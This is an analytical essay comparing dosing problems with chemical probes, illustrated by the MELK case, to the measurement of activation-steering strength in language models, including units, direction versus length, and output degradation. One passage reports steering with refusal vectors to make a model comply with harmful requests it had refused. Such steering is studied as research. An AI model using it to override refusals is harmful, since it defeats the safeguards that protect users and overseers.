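Biologists skip the inactive control more often than any other. It is useful only if it hits the same off-targets as the probe, and many controls may not. Most differ from their probe by a single non-hydrogen atom. Sterling and colleagues, citing Lee and Schapira's *The Promise and Peril of Chemical Probe Negative Controls* (2021), warn that even this small a change can reduce activity against 80% of the probe's targets. Suppose a probe has ten off-targets, one of which causes the phenotype, and the control hits only two of them. If each off-target is equally likely to be the cause, the control will miss it four times in five. When it does, the cells will stay unchanged and the experimenter will wrongly attribute the phenotype to the probe's intended target.

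THZ1 probably has this problem. It inhibits CDK7 by bonding to it permanently, and its control, THZ1-R, lacks the group of atoms that forms the bond. But THZ1 also bonds to CDK12 and CDK13 in this way, so THZ1-R shouldn't form the bond with them either. A phenotype that appears with THZ1 but not with THZ1-R could come from inhibiting any of the three.

Too high a dose can also spoil the control in the opposite direction. UNC0737, the control for UNC0638, differs from it by one added methyl group, which makes it more than 300 times weaker on the target. If potency behaves like a dissociation constant, a dose at which UNC0638 occupies 90% of the target lets UNC0737 occupy at most 3%. At ten times that dose, the control could occupy up to 23%, and at a hundred times, up to 75%. The control might then produce the phenotype through the target itself, leading a careful experimenter to reject the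 correct conclusion that the target is responsible.

So at a moderate dose, a control that reproduces the phenotype is good evidence that the target doesn't cause it, but a control that does nothing is only modest evidence that the target does, unless someone has tested the control on the same wide range of proteins as the probe. Workman, and Sanfelice and colleagues, both call for such testing.

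Many biologists have no inactive control to use. In late 2024 the Portal listed controls for 332 of its 803 probes, and Workman says vendors sell few of the controls that chemists have published. But the 92% in the survey covers only probes for which a control exists.

### What a second probe can rule out

An orthogonal probe is useful only if its off-targets differ from those of the first probe. The Chemical Probes Portal's *Controls for chemical probes* calls this "likely (but not guaranteed)", and uses the same words for the chance that an inactive control shares the probe's off-targets.

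A second probe most obviously fails to rule out off-target effects when both probes also block a close relative of the target. UNC1999 blocks EZH1 as well as EZH2, and the other EZH2 probes also do so to some degree, so adding a second one won't help a biologist tell the two enzymes apart. Disagreement between two probes can also be ambiguous. Most of the papers that checked AZD2014 against another inhibitor used rapamycin or one of its derivatives. AZD2014 blocks both of the protein complexes that contain the kinase mTOR, whereas rapamycin mainly blocks one of them, so the two could give different results even if neither has an off-target effect.

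At high enough concentrations, two unrelated compounds may both poison cells through different mechanisms, and the experimenter will see matching results. Sterling and colleagues noticed that many of the second inhibitors in their sample were structurally related to the first, unselective, or used at high concentrations, but still counted them all as orthogonal inhibitors. The 42% of papers that passed this test therefore include some in which the second inhibitor provided little additional evidence.

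### The case of MELK

MELK, the supposed cancer protein that Blagg and Workman use as a warning, is a kinase that is most abundant in dividing cells and that many tumours overproduce. *MELK is an oncogenic kinase essential for mitotic progression* (2014) reported that basal-like breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease, needs MELK to grow. A compound called OTSSP167 seemed to fit this finding, because it blocked MELK at a very low concentration and worked against many kinds of tumour in the laboratory. It went into a clinical trial.

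In *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*, Huang, Seo and colleagues (2017) compared the dose of OTSSP167 that blocks MELK with the dose that affects cells. OTSSP167 halved the activity of the isolated enzyme at 0.5 nanomolar, but halved the growth of breast cancer cells over three days only at 14 to 106 nanomolar, depending on the cell line. In the test tube, OTSSP167 starts to block other kinases that drive breast cancer at roughly the same concentrations. It halved the activity of mTOR at 36 nanomolar, CDK7 at 49 and PIK3CA at 67.

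These test-tube figures aren't conclusive on their own, although they look damning. OTSSP167 competes with ATP for the same pocket, so if a cell holds 50 times as much ATP as the test tube did, blocking half of MELK's activity would take a concentration of about 13 nanomolar. The figures for the other kinases would change too.

Huang and colleagues got around this difficulty by developing a more selective compound, HTH-01-091. They tested it and OTSSP167 on about 140 kinases, both at 1 micromolar. OTSSP167 inhibited 67% of the kinases by more than 90%, while HTH-01-091 inhibited only 4% that strongly. Like OTSSP167, HTH-01-091 competes with ATP, but it is 21 times weaker on isolated MELK. If both compounds slowed cells by blocking MELK, and entered them equally well, HTH-01-091 should need about 21 times the dose. In the three basal-like cell lines tested, that would be 0.3 to 0.7 micromolar.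 It took 4 to 9 micromolar, which is 12 to 14 times as much as blocking MELK can explain.

Poor entry into the cells is an unlikely explanation for such a shortfall. Cells tend to destroy MELK once an inhibitor has bound to it, so its disappearance is a sign that the inhibitor has bound. In *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required for cancer growth*, Giuliano, Lin and colleagues (2018) found that 1 micromolar of HTH-01-091 removed nearly all the MELK from another cell line, Cal51.

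Huang and colleagues then deleted the MELK gene from one of the basal-like lines. The cells grew at the normal rate, and both OTSSP167 and much higher doses of HTH-01-091 slowed them just as much as before. Even HTH-01-091, the more selective compound, was therefore acting on something other than MELK at those doses. Cells can adapt to the loss of a gene while researchers are growing them, so the team also added a tag to MELK that let them destroy the protein within four hours. Those cells kept growing normally for nine days.

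Overdosing appeared to confirm the belief in MELK but didn't create it. The 2014 result rested mainly on short hairpin RNAs, which stop a cell from making a chosen protein. Huang and colleagues found that three different hairpins against MELK all slowed the cells, and also slowed cells with no MELK. The results from these supposedly independent tools had matched one another and the drug's, even though each hairpin had effects that didn't depend on MELK.

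The original team has withdrawn only part of its claim. In a 2018 *Correction*, Wang, Li and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, acknowledge that the hairpins had substantial off-target effects and say that other targets probably explain why the inhibitors still work without MELK. But they maintain that MELK plays a role in the growth of cancer cells. In one cell line, they report, cells needed MELK when 250 were growing in a well but not when 25,000 were. They also note that adding back a form of MELK that the hairpins couldn't suppress had rescued the cells, so some of the original effect was real.

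Huang and colleagues don't rule out that blocking MELK contributes to OTSSP167's effects, either. Testing this would require giving cells a mutant MELK that works normally but that the drug can't bind. If those cells survived the drug better, blocking MELK must be part of how it harms them. But the deletion experiment does show that MELK's role can't be inferred from OTSSP167's effects, because the drug is just as toxic to cells without MELK.

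### The rule of two

Sterling and colleagues want every study to follow a "rule of two" by using at least two compounds at recommended concentrations, either two orthogonal probes or a probe and its inactive control. Many cancer journals already expect authors to use more than one RNA reagent and at least two cell lines, and testing a second compound takes just a few more wells on a plate. Authors should also show that the probe engages its target in the cells under study, and then keep to the concentration at which they showed this.

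In the text of their proposal, Sterling and colleagues say that researchers must use both an inactive control and an orthogonal probe if both exist. Their checklist for journal reviewers is less strict. Its first three items, which cover the choice of probe, the concentration and target engagement, are compulsory. The last two cover the inactive control and the orthogonal probe, and a paper needs to meet only one of them. A paper on UNC1999 that used an orthogonal probe but not the inactive control could therefore satisfy the checklist and still break the rule in the text.

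Either version would probably have shown that OTSSP167's effect on the cells did not come from inhibiting MELK, since a second, more selective MELK inhibitor barely slowed their growth at doses that should have been enough to inhibit it. However, the hairpin results showed that even three reagents can agree by accident when the phenotype is slow growth or death, so using two is not a sufficient safeguard. The requirements on concentration and target engagement do more to prevent accidental agreement than a second compound does, because they limit the unrelated damage either compound can cause.

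Practical Fragments suggested in 2023 that journals add the checklist to their publication requirements. None appears to have done so by late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey. Sanfelice and colleagues, writing for the Portal in 2024, still called the recommended concentration "crucial, yet underused". In Kolbington's *A decade of supporting robust scientific discovery* (2025), Workman says that experimental biologists commonly don't know about the problem or about the Portal's advice. All 11 of the fully compliant papers in the 2023 survey had a chemical biologist among their authors. This is consistent with Workman's explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if anyone had counted the chemical biologists on the other 256 papers.

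## How steering strength is measured

A steering strength of 5 means that researchers multiplied the steering vector by 5 before adding it to the model's activation. This number does not include the original length of the vector or the length of the activation, so its meaning varies between experiments. By contrast, a concentration of 1 micromolar is the same number of molecules per litre in every laboratory, even if less of the compound reaches the protein in one cell than in another.

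A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. In the earlier two-number example, the steering vector (2, −1) has a length of about 2.24, and the activation (2, 2) has a length of about 2.83. At α = 1, the push is 79% as long as the activation. If the activation had been (200, 200), the same push would have been less than 1% as long and would have had little effect.

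Real vectors and activations also differ in length. *Genesis Steering* computed refusal vectors from different sets of examples, and their lengths on one model ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, so the same α could produce a change about twice as large with one vector as with another. Activation length can also change within a few layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 in a model with 2 billion parameters. The amount of change can differ even between models trained from the same base model. In two such models used in *Genesis Steering*, which differed in their later training, the median activation length rose by 36% and 14% between layers 13 and 16.

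### The units in use

The conventional unit is the raw coefficient, the α that multiplies the steering vector exactly as the subtraction produced it. Setting α = 1 adds the full difference between the two averages. But raw coefficients can make long vectors look better than they are, as *Genesis Steering* pointed out in October 2026. It used steering vectors of equal length, then calculated what the raw coefficients would have been. With most vectors, getting the model to comply with a typical harmful request it had refused took a push of about the same length. A push of 6.8, for example, is 1.15 times the longest vector but 2.46 times the shortest, so the longest would seem more than twice as efficient in raw units, even though equal pushes worked about equally well.

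Researchers can avoid this by dividing the vector by its own length, so that the coefficient equals the length of the push. That makes vectors comparable at one layer of one model, but it doesn't account for the activation's length. A push of length 20 is 27% as long as an activation of length 75 and 11% as long as one of length 188.

Relative strength takes both lengths into account. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

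η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the model's unsteered activations at that layer. (For a unit-length vector, this is just |α| / r.) Raj also rescales all the vectors at a layer to a common length, so that α means the same for every behaviour there, and uses η for comparisons between layers and models.

Some steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. For these vectors, researchers may instead express strength as a multiple of the highest value the corresponding feature reaches on ordinary text.

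The average r may not fit every token. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides the change in each activation by that activation's own length, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the push to each token during steering. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the activation of the last token in many prompts. At a fixed layer, the standard deviation of its length was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the average in the four models they studied. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found much wider variation in Google's Gemma models, and an unusual length for the first token of a prompt in Llama and Qwen models. An average therefore works well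 for most tokens in Llama and Qwen, but less well in Gemma.

### Disagreements about relative strength

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measures steering strength in multiples of the steering vector's own length and argues against using the activation's length as the unit. In the model it steers, activations at the chosen layers have average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would be roughly seven times as large as any contrast in the data, and the paper predicts that it would produce broken text.

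This is a good argument against starting at a relative strength of 1, but not against the ratio itself, because a relative strength of about 0.14 gives the push that *FearCaut-Qwen* prefers. Unlike the ratio, the vector's own length shows how far apart the two sets of examples lie on average, and so how far the model's activations move when the text itself changes. If a paper reports both the ratio and the length, readers can judge whether a push stays within that distance.

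Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) need much stronger steering. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, they set steering strength as a multiple of the average activation length, and observe that the steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation or longer. They use different models and kinds of vector, and they train a second model to move steered activations back towards ordinary ones, which may let them steer more strongly. Whether a relative strength of 1 is high or low therefore depends on the set-up.

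Researchers also disagree about how to compare layers within one model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them by the absolute length of the push and uses relative strength only to compare models. Raj and *Steering the Language Axis* both warn that the same α can mean very different pushes at different layers.

A result in *Look Before You Steer* gives some support to the absolute measure. The pushes were scaled to the activation's length, so their relative strength was the same at layers 22 and 24. But at layer 24 steering broke down and the output became incoherent, which the paper attributes to an absolute push about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22. Another possible explanation is that layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, so few layers remain to absorb the disturbance. The result can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that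 equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect.

### One coefficient, two changes

Suppose an activation has length 100 and the steering vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. Adding α times the steering vector gives a steered activation that is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 100 and α. Its length is √(100² + α²), and it is rotated from the original activation by an angle whose tangent is α / 100.

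| Steering strength | Relative strength | Turn | New length, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 11° | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 300 | 3 | 72° | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 84° | 10.05 |

Steering mainly changes the activation's direction when the steering strength α is low and mostly increases its length when α is high, because the rotation can never exceed 90 degrees while the length can grow without limit. Raising α from 300 to 1,000 rotates the activation only 13 degrees further but more than triples its length. If the model's behavior changes when α rises from 20 to 300, it is impossible to tell from α alone whether the new direction or the new length is responsible.

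Lengthening an activation weakens the influence of every later layer on its final direction. In the equations that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use to describe a transformer, each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream. Normalisation removes most of the information about length, but the layer adds its output to the original, unnormalised stream. If a later layer adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to the activation, it turns an activation of length 100 by 17 degrees, but one of length 316 by only 5.

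Real steering vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to the activation. A moderate push shortens the activation if the vector points partly against it. At an angle of 120 degrees, for example, a push of 50 reduces the activation's length from 100 to 87. Since activations at different tokens have different lengths and different angles to the vector, the same coefficient can turn some of them much further than others.

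### What direction and length each do

Aparin and Gaintseva separated changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxic comments and two on positive or negative sentiment. First they trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's activations. For these concepts, classifiers given only the activation's direction did almost as well as those given all of it, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance.

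Aparin and Gaintseva then steered the models to test the effect of activation length. They measured each activation's direction by its alignment with the concept, which is 0 when the activation is at right angles to the steering vector and 1 when it points the same way. One method rotated every activation to a chosen alignment and kept its length. Another added enough of the steering vector to each activation to reach the same alignment, and let the length grow. An activation that starts at right angles to the vector and reaches an alignment of 0.7 has turned 44 degrees, and addition makes it 1.4 times as long.

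At high strengths, the rotated models did much worse, with a sharp rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) and a larger loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested changing only the activation's length while keeping the alignment at 0.7. Making it 1.2 times as long lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the original length, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. They tried no larger multiple, so the best length may be greater.

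Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that fixing an activation's length limits how much it can carry. If the concept's component is 0.7 of that length, the component that carries everything else shrinks to 71% of its former length. Making the whole activation 1.2 times as long brings that component back to 86%, and plain addition leaves it intact. This explanation seems incomplete, though, because the next layer normalises its input and so receives the same mixture regardless of length. The benefit more likely comes from how a longer activation combines with the outputs of later layers. If those layers respond badly to an unfamiliar direction, a longer activation would dilute their response.

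In the same study, when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same amount of the vector to every token, restoring the original length afterward made little difference. Length seems to have mattered mainly when they forced every token to the same alignment. All of these tests steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so other layers may behave differently.

Researchers should report how much steering turns the activation and changes its length, as well as the coefficient. Methods that hold the length fixed, such as Dalili and colleagues' method, make it easier to attribute an effect to the change in direction. But they may damage the model more at high strengths, and a reader could mistake that damage for an effect of the concept.

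### How units produced a false trend

The choice of unit can also determine what a study appears to find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked several supposed similarities between language models and brains in 17 models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they tested whether larger models are easier to steer towards a concept. They note that nobody had established this, and that the one systematic study across model sizes had found steering less effective in larger models.

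Wu and colleagues built a steering vector for each concept, such as Paris, from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. Following a common procedure, they first added the raw vector at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient and recorded the probability of the target word's first token. In the Qwen3 series, the effect rose steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter model, so it looked like an ability that emerges with size.

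But the relative steering strength differed between models. The raw vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activation, so some models were steered more than twice as strongly as others. This alone can't explain the trend, because the ratio had no clear relation to model size and so wouldn't produce a steady increase. Wu and colleagues suspected two other choices: how they scored the effect, and the fixed layer and strength, which they call the operating point.

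They changed all three. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. For the concept Paris, for example, they scored how much more likely related words became relative to words about a matched concept, Tokyo. A concept passed only if the vector for its matched concept had the reverse effect and random vectors did not produce the effect. They chose the layer and strength using some of their 24 concepts, then tested those settings on the rest. The table shows these results alongside those at a fixed setting, where the vector was added two thirds of the way through the model at a relative strength of 1.

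| Parameters | Average effect, chosen setting | Concepts that passed, chosen setting | Concepts that passed, fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.4 | 71% | 50% |
| 1.7 billion | 17.2 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 billion | 6.9 | 79% | 25% |
| 8 billion | 13.2 | 79% | 50% |
| 14 billion | 13.1 | 75% | 25% |

The fixed setting could have led to the opposite mistake of concluding that steering stops working in larger models. With the chosen settings, steering worked at every size, and its effect showed no clear trend with size. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

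Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this interval doesn't rule out a real increase, and they estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to exclude a rise of 0.3 per doubling. Even a rise at the top of the interval would add only about 3.3 between the smallest and largest of these models, whose average effect is about 12. But the interval comes from resampling the concepts, so it may understate the uncertainty from comparing just five separately trained models.

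Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the apparent trend, but their test only partly supports this. They tested all four combinations of raw or relative units with a fixed or chosen setting, using the corrected score each time. None showed a significant trend. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. This suggests that correcting the score was enough, but it doesn't show what correcting the units alone would have done.

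With relative units and a chosen setting, the slope was again +0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts would normally widen an interval by about 40%, and this one was eight times as wide, so something else must have added to the uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that a common procedure can produce a trend that better measurements don't support, but it is unclear how much of that trend came from the units.

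Wu and colleagues also steered at a range of relative strengths up to 8. The effect rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then fell as steering degraded the model's output. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so the same relative strength can be near the peak for one model and past it for another. Wu and colleagues warn that equal relative strengths may not have equal effects.

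The useful range of strengths can also be narrow. In one example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was asked for a short everyday story. At a relative strength of 0.2, the Paris vector moved the story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, in fluent English. At 0.35, the model kept repeating "Parisian" and "Paris France". If the vector was at right angles to the activation, the higher strength rotated the activation by only 19 degrees, compared with 11 at the lower strength, and made it just 6% longer than before steering.

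## How a model's output changes as steering strength rises

In the Paris example, raising the relative strength from 0.2 to 0.35 turned a fluent story into repetition. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Taimeskhanov and colleagues tried to explain such changes mathematically. A full transformer is too complicated to solve exactly, so they proved most of their results for a much simpler model and looked for the same behaviour in eleven real models.

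### The simplified model

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. The paper's example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. The context, meaning the text before the next token, contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab", but the next token can come from any concept. A token's probability depends only on the context's concept, and it is always highest when that concept is the token's own.

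This model, which has no attention or stacked layers, keeps one vector for each context and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its data exactly. They build the steering vector in the usual way, as a difference between two averages.

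They admit that real text mixes concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a neat set of words. In return for these simplifications, they get an exact formula. Let M(z) be the average logarithm of token z's probability after contexts with the concept, minus the same average after contexts without it. At steering strength α, a token that had probability p(z) now has probability

p(z) × e^(αM(z)) / S

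where S is the sum of p × e^(αM) over all tokens. M(z) is therefore the slope at which the token's score rises with α. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### An example with three words

Suppose a model continues the prompt "This morning I feel" with "tired" 90% of the time, "happy" 9% and "ecstatic" 1%, and researchers steer it towards joy. Suppose also that the slopes are 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "tired". A slope of 2 means the word is about seven times as likely after joyful contexts as after other contexts.

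| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

"Happy" belongs to the concept, and its score rises with α, but its probability peaks at 0.32, near α = 2.25, and then falls. Probabilities add up to 1, so a word's probability rises only while its slope (how fast its score rises with α) is above the average slope of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at 0.11 because "tired" has nearly all the probability and a slope of 0. The average climbs as steering moves probability to words with steeper slopes. Once it passes 1, which is the slope of "happy", that word loses more probability to "ecstatic" than it gains from "tired".

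Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens with any vocabulary. Nearly every token's probability has a single peak, but tokens with the highest slope only become more likely, and those with the lowest only become less likely. Tokens in the target concept always peak at a higher α than tokens outside it. There should be a range of strengths between the two sets of peaks where the concept's words are common but the model doesn't yet produce only one or two of them.

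That range shifts with the prompt, so a strength that works for a gloomy prompt can be too high for a cheerful one. For example, if the starting probabilities had been 0.10 for "ecstatic", 0.40 for "happy" and 0.50 for "tired", "happy" would have peaked at α = 0.8.

The same table also fits a less welcome case, in which steering raises the probability of an unrelated word. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so slopes of 1, 0 and −1 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the middle word is "hungry", which has nothing to do with joy and has a slope of 0, while "tired" has a slope of −1 because it appeared often in the comparison texts. At α = 1, the model picks "hungry" 20% of the time and "ecstatic" only 6%. The steering has mostly taken probability away from "tired", and most of it has gone to "hungry", which was already the second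 most likely word.

### Whole concepts and average loss

The total probability of the target concept's words never falls as steering strength rises. It follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as it nears 1. This is a standard logistic curve, except that its horizontal axis is stretched by an amount that depends on the prompt.

Pinto cited this result as one reason to compare whole steering curves between ordinary chat and an agent that uses tools. The fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings, but their midpoints differed. In Gemma 3 12B, the agent reached half of the maximum effect at 62% of the strength that chat needed. Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more strength as an agent, though that difference was no longer clear in a stricter analysis. The theorem covers only one context at a time, so it doesn't predict these shifts. The shifts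 show that a strength chosen in one setting can be much too high or too low in another.

If all the tokens of a concept outside the target have lower slopes than every other token, the concept's probability keeps falling as steering strength rises. If the concept contains neither the token with the steepest slope nor the one with the lowest, its probability approaches zero, sometimes after first rising, as it does for "hungry". In the paper's summary of the theorem, such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but the limit is zero in both the theorem and the proof.

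To measure the effect on the model as a whole, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. For small α, they find

increase in loss ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of the slopes, averaged over contexts. In the joy example V is about 0.12. Steering at α = 0.1 adds 0.0006 to the loss on that prompt and 1 percentage point to the joy words. Doubling α to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in joy words but quadruples the increase in loss. The first small push is therefore cheap, and each further one costs more.

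There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small step in either direction can only raise it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but this follows only if training is perfect. A real model isn't at the exact minimum, so some small push might in principle improve its predictions.

### Very large pushes in a real transformer

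One of their results does apply to real transformers. Later layers work on normalised copies of the residual stream, so their outputs stay limited in size while the added steering vector keeps growing with α. Eventually the added vector becomes much larger than both the original activation and everything the later layers add. The final normalisation then removes the length and leaves only the steering vector's direction.

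As steering strength rises, the model's scores converge to those it would compute from the steering vector alone. In the limit, a question about tax law and a request for a soup recipe would get the same probabilities for the next token.

Normalisation keeps a transformer's scores finite, so as steering strength rises, its output settles into a fixed mixture of tokens. The loss then levels off because the prompt no longer affects the output. In the simplified model, by contrast, "ecstatic" eventually takes all the probability and the loss grows without limit.

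### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the model under test, given an empty prompt.

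The results matched the predictions about loss most closely. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss rose on both sides of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. Token probabilities also changed much as predicted when the researchers steered a middle or late layer. At α = 200, the most likely words for joy included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for evil included "murderous" and "deadly". Most of the tokens they plotted became more likely and then less likely as α rose, while a few kept becoming more likely. But they plotted only the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, a tiny and unusual part of the vocabulary.

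The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would become most probable. In the simplified model, they are the ones with the steepest slopes. In the real models, this was true at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers. Steering an early layer also raised the probability of many tokens that had little to do with the concept.

To test the predicted S-curve, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. They found the prediction "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. In some cases the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated before the concept could become dominant.

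One mismatch was partly a measurement error. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear early, fade and then return. The early texts contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed much of the early peak. This looks like the "hungry" effect in the three-word example, where loosely related words that are already fairly common can rise first and then give way to words that fit the concept better. A researcher who stopped at the early peak would have wrongly concluded that the vector was already making the text evil.

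The original judge was also told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Output at a large α could therefore score high just by repeating synonyms.

### Separating preference from usefulness

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a model's tendency towards the concept, which they call preference, separately from its ability to produce coherent text that does the task, which they call utility. When asked for a restaurant review, a model with high utility writes a readable one, whether or not it praises the food.

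For each prompt, they take a matched pair of answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. They then compute

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log(U / (1 − U)), with U = P₊ + P₋

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Suppose P₊ is 2% and P₋ is 8%. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.) If steering changes them to 3% and 1%, the odds in favour of the concept go from 1:4 to 3:1, but U falls from 10% to 4%. By this measure, the model has gained preference and lost utility.

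The method assumes that preference and utility are independent. Its measure of utility, U, may also exaggerate the damage, because U falls whether the missing 6 percentage points went to gibberish or to another good review with different wording.

Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As they increased steering strength, preference rose linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before stabilising. The curves were similar when they changed the models' weights instead of adding a vector, so the trade-off isn't limited to steering vectors.

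Their explanation is that ordinary activations occupy a limited region, which they call a manifold, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the further they lie from it. They describe the loss of reliability with a factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

where m is the steering strength, m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the ordinary region, and L and p set how fast reliability falls. Utility is a constant multiple of D plus an offset. Preference is a straight line in m multiplied by D, plus another offset. These formulas fit the measured curves very well, accounting for more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

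The fits are weaker support than they seem. Xu and colleagues allow D to differ between positive and negative strengths, so as written the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight. Formulas that flexible will fit many smooth curves. They also assume the distance from ordinary activations to derive the formula, and the fits don't measure it.

Normalisation could also produce the same shapes. In the three-word example, the preference for "ecstatic" over "tired" is log(0.01 / 0.90) + 2α, which is a straight line. But a real transformer's scores have to level off because the final normalisation removes the activation's length. This would flatten the preference curve even if later layers processed strange inputs perfectly.

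Steering can also reduce utility without strange inputs. In the same example, the prompt calls for "tired", and steering cuts its probability from 90% to less than 1%. The simplified model has no later layers that could malfunction, so the drop occurs only because the push displaces the expected answer.

A successful push towards joy should cause displacement, so the effects of displacement can still be evidence about the joy direction. Damage from unfamiliar activations is weaker evidence about that direction, because it is more like the general toxicity of a compound at a high dose.

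### Whether unfamiliar activations cause the damage

Luo and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many image tools, on a billion activations that a Llama model produced while processing web text. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it half and half with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result keeps much of the original content but looks more like an ordinary activation.

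This correction should help only if unfamiliar activations cause some of the damage. It might make the text more fluent just by weakening the push, but that would weaken the concept too, as lowering α does. Luo and colleagues therefore measured both the concept's presence and the text's fluency over a range of strengths, and found that the correction gave more of the concept at the same level of fluency.

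They found this with 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, vectors for three personality traits, and vectors for positive or negative sentiment. The improvement was largest when the push was at least as long as the average activation. Diffusion models trained with more computing power also gave better results, which suggests that the benefit comes from what they learned about ordinary activations, not just from adding and removing noise.

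This is good evidence that unfamiliar activations cause some of the damage, but the correction doesn't remove the trade-off. In one test on the trait "evil", a coefficient of 2 without the correction and a coefficient of 3 with it both gave a fluency score of 34 out of 100. Displacement may explain part of the remaining damage. The correction also treats each token separately, so it can miss an activation that looks ordinary by itself but is wrong for its place in a sentence. Nobody yet knows how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar activations and how much from displacement.

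*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) offers weaker support. Its model keeps only the strongest features at certain points, so later layers can discard unfamiliar components added by steering. As strength rose, fluency fell more slowly than in a standard model, and the best concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the standard model. But the two models differ in their basic architecture, so the filtering may not explain these results.

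Steering can also produce activations unlike the model's usual ones without moving them far. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. They then replaced the model's activation with a series of points between two days. When the points followed the loop, the most likely answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. When the points followed a straight line, as in ordinary steering, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

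Both ends of each line were averages of ordinary activations. The model's answers became abnormal in the middle and returned to normal at the other end, so the problem came from cutting across the loop, not from moving too far. At least for concepts with such an orderly arrangement, the distance an activation has moved is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar it has become.

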